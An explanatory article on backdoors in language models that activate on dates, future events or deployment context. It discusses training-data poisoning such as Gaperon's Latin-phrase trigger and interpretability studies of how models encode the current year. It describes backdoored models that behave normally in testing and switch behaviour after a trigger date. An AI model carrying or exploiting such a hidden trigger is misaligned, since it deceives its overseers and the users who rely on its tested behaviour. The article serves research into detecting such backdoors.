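# Dates, future events and deployment context as backdoor triggers in language models: what the models represent internally

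## Backdoors, triggers and why a date can serve as one

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. The idea comes from work on image recognition, and *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors in language models, uses the older definition, in which the model gives normal output on benign inputs and the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present.

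Godey and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, describe a family of English-French language models in which they deliberately planted two harmless backdoors for other researchers to study. For one of them, they added 25,600 samples to the pre-training text (the huge body of writing from which a model first learns to predict the next word). In each sample, the same phrase of three Latin words appeared in ordinary English text, which then continued in French. The phrase is nine tokens long, a token being a word or piece of a word that a model takes in. Given the phrase, the smallest finished model switches to French more than 89% of the time, and the two larger ones more than 98%. Without it, the models continue in English.

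The Latin phrase is a fixed-string trigger, meaning one exact sequence of tokens. A semantic trigger depends on what the input means, so many wordings satisfy it. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that turns negative whenever a prompt concerns a certain politician. Terminology in this field is somewhat inconsistent. Das and colleagues contrast "syntactic" with "semantic" triggers, while *Rethinking Reasoning* uses "explicit" and "implicit" and counts writing style as implicit. *Lethe* (2025) classes conditions on meaning or topic as "triggerless", although they are still triggers that have no fixed wording.

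A situational trigger is a semantic trigger that concerns the model's own circumstances, such as today's date or whether real people are using it. For example, a version of Gaperon that ignored Latin and instead switched to French from 2027 onwards would have a situational trigger.

### The trigger as a yes-or-no function

Write x for the whole input and T(x) for a function that returns 1 when the trigger condition holds and 0 when it does not. The model gives its ordinary output when T(x) = 0 and the planted one when T(x) = 1. What varies between kinds of trigger is how T works:

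- String condition: T(x) = 1 if x contains the string s.
- Year condition: T(x) = 1 if year(x) ≥ y, where year(x) is the year that the input implies.
- News condition: T(x) = 1 if date(x) > c, where date(x) is when the event in the input happened and c is the model's training cutoff.

A simple text search can check the string condition. The year condition is harder to check because the model has to get year(x) from the prompt or from its training. Often the source is a stated date, meaning a date written into the prompt, usually in the system prompt (the instructions that an operator puts before the conversation and that the user does not see). Sometimes the prompt has only hints, like a software version or a remark about last week's election. If it has no clues, the model is left with whatever default it learned in training. Even that default may not be a single year. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar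 and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that the year implied by a model's verb tenses can differ from the year it gives when asked.

A model has little or no training data from after its training cutoff, which Van Adrichem's group lists as September 2020 for the Pythia models and December 2023 for Llama 3.1. The news condition can be written as simply as the year condition, but a model has no stored date for an event that happened after its cutoff. It can only compute a substitute for date(x), such as how unfamiliar the event is. Unfamiliarity is a rough guide, because a village election from 1987 may have left no more trace in the training data than one that has not happened yet.

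T describes the condition the trainer had in mind, but the model learns whatever function fits the training examples. If every example of a year condition contained the characters "2027", a model could fit them all by checking for that string, and nobody would notice until a prompt used a phrase like "the year after 2026" instead. The label "date-triggered" therefore describes how a model behaves on the inputs people have tried, but doesn't establish whether anything inside the model corresponds to a date.

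### Why a date is unlike a password

Some triggers, like passwords, work only when someone who knows them types them in. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, distinguishes triggers that an attacker sets off from common words that ordinary users set off unknowingly. A date trigger requires even less action, because the operator's software writes today's date into the system prompt and users paste in the morning's news to summarize. If a backdoor is set to activate from a certain day on, its condition holds from then on in every conversation that includes the current date. Before that day, the condition holds only if somebody states a false date.

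Password triggers also differ from future dates and events in the training data available for them. A trainer can write as many genuine examples of a password as they like, but text from before the cutoff cannot contain genuine news from after it. That text does mention 2031, in bond prospectuses, climate projections and science fiction, but none of it was written in 2031. A model that responds to a future year or to later news is therefore extrapolating from substitutes for real examples. Testers have the same problem, because a prompt with a made-up future date is also a substitute, and the model may or may not treat it like a real one.

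Researchers have trained models whose behaviour depends on the current year or on news from after training. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite backdoors that respond to the year as one reason to study how models represent it. The discussion below does not draw on the original reports of those experiments or give their figures. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of backdoor, which counts how often its trigger has appeared and activates once the count passes a threshold, regardless of the date.

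### Tools for looking inside

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer reads this vector and adds to it. This is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write one layer's step in a form that simplifies to

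h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. A(ℓ) is what the layer's attention part adds by bringing in information from other tokens, and M(ℓ) is what the layer's MLP, a small network that works on each token separately, adds. The vector at any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon has 32 layers, and the vector has 4,096 numbers. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last position can combine information from the entire prompt, and researchers often look there first.

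The general word for these intermediate numbers is activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some property off them:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

The prediction ŷ might be a year. The researcher runs the model on prompts whose year is known, saves h at some layer, fits the weights W and the offset b, and then tests the probe on new prompts, all without changing the model. In a regression, g leaves the result unchanged; in a classifier, it turns scores into probabilities. Accuracy alone means little, a point *Excess Separability* (2026) takes from earlier work on probes. It needs a comparison, such as the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained on random labels. If the probe fails, that shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that layer and token.

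Steering goes beyond reading. It adds a chosen direction v to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. A common way to get v is to average the activations over one kind of prompt and subtract the average over another kind. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found his directions by a related statistical method and used them to change the output language of small models. Qwen 3.5-2B normally answers English prompts with no Chinese, but a push along the language direction at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese. A push of the same size in a random direction gave 2.7%. This comparison is needed because any large enough push will change a model's output in some way.

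Steering is one kind of causal intervention, the general term for changing an activation during a run to see whether the output changes. Another is activation patching, which Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, applied to the Latin phrase. They ran the model three times. The clean run contained the phrase, and they saved its activations. In the corrupt run they replaced the phrase's token vectors with noise, so the model stayed in English. The patched run repeated the corrupt one, except that they put back a single saved activation. For each run they took the gap between the model's scores for French and for English words, and computed

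recovery = 100 × (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

As an invented example, if the gap is 8 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupt run and 3 in the patched run, patching that one activation restores 50% of the effect. Ablation does the reverse, removing something from a clean run to see what stops working.

### Present in the activations, or used by the model

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues list several ways this can happen. The probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property. Later layers may never use the information. A powerful enough probe may even compute the property itself from information that the model never combines.

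Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from the networks' internal vectors with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was about the same for networks trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense. Much of the tense information apparently came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a companion test, probe accuracy was only 60% to 63% for networks that started with random word vectors.

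Those networks were small and used a design that transformers have since replaced. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model they had told to answer True or False deceptively. They split the model's activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with an existing truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The two top-16 lists shared two features.

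Removing 16 shared features, meaning ones that ranked high on both counts (drawn from longer lists), flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing 16 features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where removing the shared features flipped 12.2% and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Removing the probe-only features changed the model's answers less than removing the shared ones did, but disturbed the probe's own reading far more.

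A probe can also miss a signal that is present. Kulumba and colleagues found a stretch of layers in which a probe for French detects nothing, although the signal that will produce French is demonstrably there.

Interventions are better evidence, but they can also mislead. If removing some information changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. A steering vector can also work through a mechanism the model does not normally use, so Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism. Results also depend on the layer. When Srivastav removed the language direction from Qwen's early or middle layers, Chinese prompts still produced 89% Chinese output. Removing it at the last layer cut that to about 18%, and the model mostly switched to English.

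Even if a probe can read the year off a backdoored model's activations almost perfectly, this is weak evidence that the backdoor uses that representation. A model without a backdoor would probably represent the year too, because it helps with tasks such as choosing a verb tense or naming the current president. A much stronger test is to keep the prompt fixed, shift the internal representation of the year from, say, 2023 to 2027, and check whether the planted behaviour appears.

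## How calendar time is encoded in a model's activations

A model could most directly apply a year condition, even to years absent from its training examples, by using an internal quantity that increases as the date gets later. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) looked for such a quantity in models that are now several generations old, and much of the later work builds on its findings.

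### Dates in the names of people, songs and headlines

Gurnee and Tegmark put together three sets of items with known dates:

- 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000
- 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020
- 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020

They ran each item through the three Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and saved the residual stream at its last token. The input was just "Cleopatra" or "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", with no date, so any information about time had to come from training. They then fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights:

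Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Each row of A is one item's activation, Y holds the true dates, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty matters because each activation in these models has 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, enough for a regression to fit chance patterns in the training items.

After the fit, turning an activation into a year takes only multiplication and addition. Suppose an activation had just three numbers, h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), and the fit gave the weights (20, −5, 4) and an offset of 1970. Then

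ŷ = 1970 + 20(0.5) − 5(−1.2) + 4(2.0) = 1970 + 10 + 6 + 8 = 1994

The table shows how well the regression fits items it was not trained on, at 60% of each model's depth. R² is the share of the variation in the true dates that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average date.

| Model | Historical figures | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
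| Llama-2 7B | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

A small neural network did about as well as the linear probe on the 70B model (0.839, 0.884 and 0.739). The fit improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The fit is good but imprecise. If the headlines were spread evenly across the decade, an R² of 0.746 would mean a typical error of about a year and a half, which is large for a condition that is supposed to switch on in a particular year.

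Asking for the release date in the prompt made almost no difference to the fit, so the model seems to compute the date even when it isn't asked to. Putting ten random tokens before the name or writing the name in capitals made the fit clearly worse. For headlines, the date was best read from the activations at a full stop added to the end.

A probe could fit dates well even if the model has no timeline, only separate features for "1960s", "1970s" and so on, because the probe could supply the order by giving each feature the right number. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted the probe with a century, decade or year missing and tested it on the missing block. They measured error as the share of items whose predictions landed closer to an item's true date than that item's own prediction did, where chance gives 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving the block out raised this error only from 0.115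 to 0.119 for historical figures, from 0.105 to 0.122 for songs, films and books, and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. They accept that a hierarchy of features with other boundaries could still produce this result.

Leaving a type of item out of the training data increased the probe's error more. For songs, films and books, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271 when the probe was tested on a type it had not been trained on, although its predictions were still in roughly the right order.

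These results show that dates can be read from the model's activations, but not that the model uses them. To test whether it does, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One of these "time neurons", in layer 19 of the 7B model, had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They set its activation to a series of fixed values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", and in all three cases this could change the decade the model predicted.

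However, the neuron's function may not be to represent dates. When it was set to zero on Wikipedia text, only two of the ten worst-affected predictions were digits of a year. Most of the others were words from titles, often after a phrase about the release of a single or an album.

### Years written as dates

A date in a system prompt is a string of digits, not a famous name. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied such strings for the years 1990 to 2024 in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. They used three formats, which in English look like 2023-07-03, 03/07/2023 and 03 July 2023. At each layer they averaged activations into one vector per year and language, and defined the step from one year to the next as

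s(y) = h̄(y+1) − h̄(y)

If every step points the same way, the years lie on a straight line. The "linearity" score is a less demanding test. It is the R² of a linear regression from the vectors to the year, so it measures how well a linear readout can recover the year, and a bent path can also score well. With only 35 years and thousands of weights, the regression can also easily overfit.

Bhatia and colleagues gave about 20 models 15,000 questions on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. Models with higher linearity scores (here taken over days, months and years together) tended to answer more accurately in English (a correlation of 0.77) and Chinese (0.75). The correlation was weaker in German (0.44) and Arabic (0.34), and very weak in Hausa (0.10).

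In Arabic and Hausa the bigger obstacle was tokenisation, the cutting of text into tokens. The Gemma 3 tokeniser splits "2034" into four separate digits, and it also breaks the Hausa month name "Oktoba" into three pieces. Bhatia and colleagues scored the damage with

F = 0.2 × split + 0.2 × delimiter + 0.1 × ΔN + 0.5 × θ

The fragmentation score combines four terms, with weights taken from human ratings. "Split" is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up a unit such as the year, "delimiter" is 1 if a separator is lost, ΔN counts the extra tokens, and θ measures how far the result is from a clean division into day, month and year. "October 10, 2034" scores 0.53 and its Hausa equivalent 0.78. Across models, more fragmentation correlated with lower accuracy on date arithmetic in Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but barely in English (−0.17). In a regression over 285,000 individual answers, fragmentation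 was the better predictor in Arabic and Hausa, while linearity was better in the other three languages. These are correlations, and two languages are weak evidence for a rule about all languages with little training text.

In plots of one Qwen 3 model's activations, the path through the years is tangled at the input. The English, German and Chinese paths have begun to straighten by layer 14 and are nearly straight by layer 21, while the Hausa years still form a clump. The model therefore doesn't yet represent a string such as "2024" as a point in time at the input, and a probe on an early layer might miss what a probe on a later layer would find. A backdoor trained on English dates might also respond less reliably to the same dates in Hausa, but this would need to be tested separately.

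### Eras as ways of writing

An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, worked with centuries instead of years. They divided English into Old (450 to 1150), Middle (1150 to 1500), Early Modern (1500 to 1700) and Modern, and Chinese into four periods with the same names, the first beginning in the 12th century BC. They gave a model 15 tasks, such as explaining how to treat a fever, first with a system prompt telling it to speak from one of these eras and then with a modern system prompt. The era vector v is the difference between the average activations under the two prompts, calculated at each layer.

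Because the tasks are the same on both sides, their content should mostly cancel out. A second version blended this vector with one from genuine historical texts. A third used a smooth curve through the era vectors, so that a setting of 1.5 gives a period between two eras. A fourth combined the blending with the curve.

The activations for the four eras form a curved path in both languages when plotted in two dimensions, and An and colleagues conclude that models encode time as a continuous curve. The evidence that the encoding is continuous is weak, because data from four broad eras can't show whether individual centuries fall in order between them. An and colleagues also chose to fit a smooth curve through the era vectors, so its smoothness isn't evidence of continuity.

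To steer a model, they add the era vector in proportion to the size of the activation it joins:

h′ = h + λ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The push added to an activation is λ times the activation's length, so with λ at 0.1, an activation of length 200 gets a push of length 20. This keeps the push in proportion at layers where activations are much larger. The experiments used values of λ between 0.05 and 0.15. When asked how to live a good life, a Qwen model with the Early Modern vector replied in spelling and grammar that resemble Shakespeare's.

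An and colleagues tested whether the vector changes what the model treats as known or only how it writes. They asked the steered models for things like famous philosophers and major inventions, and measured what share of the people and things they named came from after the target era. Even with the best steering method for each model, this leakage averaged 18.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, 26.0% for both Gemma-2-9B and the base Qwen2.5-14B, and 29.9% for the instruction-tuned Qwen. No method was best for all four models, and the standard deviations were often about as large as the averages.

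They also tried to take the style out. From sentences with the same meaning in old and modern wording, they worked out the main directions of stylistic difference, and subtracted from the era vector whatever lay along them:

v_cog = v − (projection of v onto the style directions)

If the era vector encoded only style, little of it should remain after style is removed. In a separate test with the fourth version of the vector, removing style lowered leakage from 19.3% to 16.9% in the base Qwen model but raised it from 27.6% to 35.9% in Gemma. It made leakage noticeably worse in the oldest era, and An and colleagues concede that current models don't fully separate "when" from "how". In one of their examples, adding the Old English vector to a Chinese request for a poem about a snowstorm produced a poem in Old English, so the vector clearly encodes a language as well as a period.

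### A curved path with a straight readout

The straight-line and curved accounts may be compatible, since they rest on different evidence. Bhatia and colleagues studied date strings covering 35 years, while An and colleagues studied more than a thousand years of changing language. The span alone doesn't explain the difference, because a linear probe dates Gurnee and Tegmark's historical figures fairly well even though they cover three thousand years. More importantly, a linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of activations can recover the date, which is possible even if the dates lie along a curved path.

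A linear readout can recover years closely even when they lie on a curve. Suppose the years 1900, 1950 and 2000 sit at −45, 0 and 45 degrees on an arc of radius 1. Their sideways positions are −0.71, 0 and 0.71, and multiplying these by about 71 and adding 1950 recovers all three years. The year 1925, at −22.5 degrees, has a sideways position of −0.38 and comes out as 1923, an error of two years.

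Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive a shape of this kind from the statistics of text. How often two years appear near each other depends mainly on the gap between them, and falls off roughly as exp(−gap/σ). From that alone they show that a simple word-embedding model, which gives each word one fixed vector, should place the year x at

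(a₁ sin k₁x, a₂ cos k₂x, a₃ sin k₃x, …)

with large slow waves first and smaller, faster ones after them. A probe that reads the slow waves gets a rough date, and each faster wave sharpens it. They found the predicted curve, ripples included, in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model.

This is probably the best reconciliation available, and it complicates steering. On a rippled path, the direction from 2023 to 2024 may differ from the overall direction of time. Pushing an activation along the probe's direction will change the probe's estimate of the year, but it may also move the activation off the path, to a point that doesn't correspond to any year. If a planted behaviour then failed to appear, that would be poor evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on the year.

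### Temporal heads

The attention part of a layer consists of units called heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) searched for heads that matter for facts tied to a year, such as who was president of South Korea in 2004, but not for timeless facts, such as the colour inside a fruit. They then set those heads' output to zero and measured the average probability of the correct answer.

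| Model | Heads removed | Facts tied to a year | Timeless facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | layer 15 head 0, layer 18 head 3 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B chat | layer 17 head 15 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | layer 10 head 13 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The effect is selective but modest, so other parts of the model must also handle the year. The same heads mattered, though less, when the prompt referred to the year of the Athens Olympics instead of giving "2004", which suggests that they respond to more than digits. Park and colleagues could also use a head to correct mistakes. They saved the output of head 3 in layer 18 from prompts that the model answered correctly, and added it to a prompt where the model had confused the years. This changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, which was correct for the date.

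### Years on a logarithmic scale

Distances between years may also shrink as the years get further away. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate how similar two years are, for every pair from 1525 to 2524. In most of the models, the formula that fitted the ratings best was one that measures each year from a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, the distance is

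d(i, j) = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |

With a reference year of R = 2025, the distance between 2015 and 2005 is log 20 − log 10, or 0.69. The years 1825 and 1815 are also ten years apart, but their distance is only 0.05. Linear probes on the Qwen models suggest that early layers treat a year mostly as a number and later layers represent it relative to the reference year. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports a related compression for lengths of time. Evenly spaced values did not give the best fit at any layer of the two models, though the compression was not always fully logarithmic.

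Li and colleagues set R to 2025 themselves, so its value doesn't show which year a model treats as the present. They thought that fitting it freely would mix in too many other influences. When they instead looked for the period whose years each model distinguished most sharply, they got 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. Even a model with no notion of "now" could show a pattern like this, because text about recent years is more plentiful and varied than text about 2400. Separate embedding models, which only turn text into vectors, also bunch distant years together.

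### No marker for the present

A backdoor triggered by the year depends on the date of the conversation, which may be unrelated to the dates mentioned in it. If a user in 2026 asks about Cleopatra, a probe on her name should give a date near 30 BC. The model may also represent the current year elsewhere in its activations, but none of these experiments looked for that directly. A model could represent the order of historical events correctly without representing the current date.

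Other signals could also be mistaken for such a point. For example, a model's activations may reflect how recently in training it saw some material, which roughly follows calendar order. Verb tense is more promising, because a model writing about 2024 has to choose between "was" and "will be". Van Adrichem and colleagues searched for the part of the activations that links a year to that choice.

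## Two separate notions of the current year

If a language model continues the words "In 1960 there", the next word will almost certainly be "was" or "were". After "In 2045 there", "will" is much more likely. The year between them at which the preferred tense changes gives an estimate of what the model treats as the present, without asking it for the date. Van Adrichem and colleagues call this the associative current year. The declarative current year is the one a model gives when asked. In the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the two seem to be separate pieces of knowledge inside the model, although both fall within about a year of the training cutoff and so look like one from the outside.

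### The year implied by verb tense

For each year y, the test adds up the model's probabilities for the next word:

p_y(past) = p(was) + p(were)

p_y(future) = p(is) + p(are) + p(will)

The associative current year is the first year in the tested range for which p_y(past) < p_y(future). In an invented example, p_y(past) is 0.62 and p_y(future) is 0.31 for 2022, but they are 0.44 and 0.50 for 2023, so the associative current year is 2023.

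Present and future forms count together because English can use the present tense for future events. For example, "In 2025 there is" could continue with "an election scheduled". The five verbs receive more than 90% of the probability on average between 1950 and 2050 in all 13 models tested, so the rule ignores very little of it. The rule does depend on the sentence being this simple. After "In 2030, they said that in 2027 there", the right verb is "were", whatever today's date is.

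Six other openings gave a similar shift from past to present. Twelve sentences with the verb before the year ("The mood was celebratory in 2024") are weaker support, because the probability of both the past and the present version rises towards the training cutoff and then drops sharply. A drop shared by both tenses mostly reflects how often the model has seen a year, not which tense goes with it. Two further probes, based on events instead of years, failed to recover the current year.

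### Comparison with known cutoffs

Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the tense test on 13 base models, which have had only pre-training. They also tried a version that adds a month ("In 2023 May there") and compared both versions with an older method based on perplexity. Five of the models are shown here.

| Model | Training cutoff | Perplexity estimate | Tense, by year | Tense, by month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
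| Pythia-1B | Sep 2020 | Mar 2020 | 2020 | Jan 2021 |
| OLMo-7B | Feb/Mar 2023 | Feb/Mar 2020 | 2022 | Jan 2023 |
| RedPajama-7B | Jun 2023 | Jun 2019 | 2021 | Jan 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 | Apr 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | Dec 2023 | Sep 2018 | 2024 | Jan 2029 |

Across all 13 models, the average error is 0.85 years for the yearly tense test, 0.75 for the monthly one and 2.71 for perplexity. OLMo2-7B accounts for more than half of the monthly error, and without it the average would be under five months. The yearly estimate was early for eight models and late for one. Early estimates make sense because people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the training data contains little text about the last months before the cutoff.

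The comparison is somewhat unfair to the perplexity method, which was designed to find something else. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They define a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month whose versions it predicts best, as distinct from the date on which its training data ends. RedPajama's training data includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but more than 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data comes from earlier versions that web crawls had picked up over the years, and the model predicts versions from mid-2019 best. June 2019 is therefore a good estimate of the model's effective cutoff, though a poor one of when its training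 data ends. The method could not have produced a date of December 2023, because the collected versions stop in April 2023.

Another weakness of perplexity is that text from some years is harder to predict than text from others. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which studies a classical Chinese model with a cutoff around 1840, adjusts for this by dividing the model's surprise at each year's annals by that of a modern reference model. It measures surprise because a base model can't report its own cutoff.

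Chat models can report a training cutoff, but they often get it wrong. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested many models on 1,713 questions about news events to find the date at which each model's accuracy falls. Grok-4's accuracy fell in late 2024, close to the November 2024 cutoff given by its developer, xAI, but the model reported November 2023. GPT-OSS-120B reported a cutoff of September 2021, two years before its accuracy fell and almost three years before the July 2024 cutoff given by OpenAI. A training cutoff is different from the current year, but the gap is similar, in that the date a model reports can differ from the date its other behaviour implies.

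### How pre-training sets the tense

OLMo 2's developers have published its training data, so van Adrichem and colleagues could check where the associative year comes from. The model was pre-trained on a large general crawl of the web and then on a smaller, better selected mix. For each stage, they built two simple counting models from a sample of the data. One counts how often the exact words "In [year] there" come before each verb, and the other counts any sentence that contains both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. They applied the same decision rule to these counts.

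| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Exact-phrase counts | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same-sentence counts | 2017 | 2023 |

All four move forward when the data changes. The models' tense probabilities are also closer to the counts than to a baseline that ignores the year, by 0.12 to 0.42 in cross-entropy (a measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities). After stage 2, the associative year hardly changes, even during fine-tuning.

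The associative year is therefore probably a by-product of millions of sentences in which particular years appear with particular verb tenses. The model could learn a link from each year to its usual tense, much as it links a country to its capital, without storing a value for "now" and comparing other years with it.

### A direction that controls tense

If tense works like a fact about a year, then some part of the activations should carry it from the year to the verb. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for that part in OLMo2-7B with distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It resembles activation patching, except that it swaps only a chosen part of an activation and learns which part to choose. Here the part was a single direction u, of length 1:

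1. Take a base prompt, such as "In 1960, there", and a source prompt with another year, such as "In 2040, there".
2. Run the model on both and save the activations at one layer and one token.
3. Run the base prompt again, but give its activation the source's value along u: h′ = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base)u
4. Check whether the verb now has the tense that fits the source year.
5. Adjust u so that this happens more often, and repeat over 20,480 pairs of prompts.

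If the base activation measures −3 along u and the source activation measures 5, the swap adds 8u to the base activation and leaves its components orthogonal to u unchanged. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of 1,024 fresh pairs in which the model produces the tense that fits the source year. The years ran from 1000 to 4000, and the search used only prompts that the model had answered with the expected tense. In 86% of pairs the two years required different tenses, so a swap that did nothing would score 14%.

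A single direction at the last token of the year was enough to control tense from layer 4 to layer 22. OLMo 2's tokenizer splits "2002" into "200" and "2", so the activation at the last token must already include information about the earlier digits.

A search this flexible could find something that works by accident, so several controls were run. A random direction scored 14%, the same as no intervention. The whole search scored 0% on a copy of the model with random weights. Other controls kept the learned direction but changed the text: the source value came from a prompt without a year ("In Amsterdam there") or from a sum ("999 − 1 + 1789 is"), or the whole test was in capitals. The table shows how often the swap still produced the expected tense.

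| Layer | Source has no year | Source is a number in a sum | Whole test in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 74% |
| 8 | 1% | 91% | 67% |
| 12 | 2% | 87% | 61% |
| 16 | 46% | 72% | 51% |
| 20 | 14% | 35% | 39% |
| 24 | 0% | 15% | 28% |

In the early layers, the direction works for any four-digit number, not just years. It works as well for 1789 in a sum as for 1789 as the year of the French Revolution. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the direction becomes specific to time in later layers, where it stops working for numbers from sums. They may be right, but it also works less and less well there for genuine years in capitals, and at layer 20 the two scores are almost equal. Part of the decline could come from the later directions being tied to the exact wording of the test.

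The controls don't rule out another problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching a learned direction can change the output as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce its output. The direction may combine a part that tracks the property but has no effect on the output with a dormant part that the model doesn't normally use. Patching then activates the dormant part, which changes the output.

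Knockouts provide some reassurance here because they don't involve a learned direction. Van Adrichem and colleagues zeroed the attention or MLP output at one token, across five neighbouring layers at a time, for 35 prompts with past years and 35 with future years. Tense changed most when they did this in early layers at the year's tokens and in late layers at the final token. This fits a simple route in which the model computes something about the year at the year's tokens and later passes it to the final token, where it has to choose a verb. Prompts with future years depended more on the year's last digit.

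However, the direction may encode much less than a date. These experiments measure only tense, so a direction that encoded just "past" or "not past" would pass every test as well as one that encoded the year on a graded scale. A backdoor set to trigger in 2027, in a model with a 2023 cutoff, would need to distinguish 2027 from 2025, and nobody has shown that this direction can distinguish them.

Other tasks may not use the same signal. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer changes with the year. They blocked attention to the year from one part of the prompt at a time. Blocking it from the name lowered the probability of the right answer when done in early to middle layers, and blocking it from the last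 token did so from the middle layers on. Information about the year therefore reaches the answer both through the representation of Ronaldo and directly through the last token's attention to the year.

Niwa and colleagues then took the activation at the end of the player's name from a prompt with one year and put it into the same prompt with a different year. This shifted the model's answer towards the player's club in the first prompt's year and had little effect on his other clubs. A general shift for that year, estimated from other people and things, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. By that stage, the model's representation is closer to a combined "Ronaldo in 2010" than to separate representations of "Ronaldo" and "2010".

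### Asking for the year

To measure a model's declarative current year, Van Adrichem and colleagues take its most probable answer to each of ten prompts and round the average to a whole year. Fine-tuned models get instructions or questions, such as "As of today, what is the year?", "Write a story, starting with the current year" and a question about which day Valentine's Day falls on. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so they get openings to complete, such as "Today, the year is". Van Adrichem and colleagues selected these prompts after considerable effort to find ten that all the models would answer with a year.

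Before fine-tuning, the models hardly have a declarative year. OLMo2-1B averages 2011 at the end of pre-training, but its answers to the ten prompts have a standard deviation of 15 years, and it assigns only about 6% probability to the year it gives. The 7B model averages 2016. Neither average matches the 2023 cutoff, and they don't consistently match the most frequent year in the training data, which is 2008 for the first stage and 2010 for the second.

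The declarative year stabilizes during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example requests and answers. Afterward, both OLMo 2 models give 2023 on every prompt, with an average probability of 60% for the 1B model and 52.5% for the 7B. Fine-tuning could have this effect because it teaches the model to answer questions, or because the examples mention 2023 so often. To separate these explanations, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B model again on altered examples.

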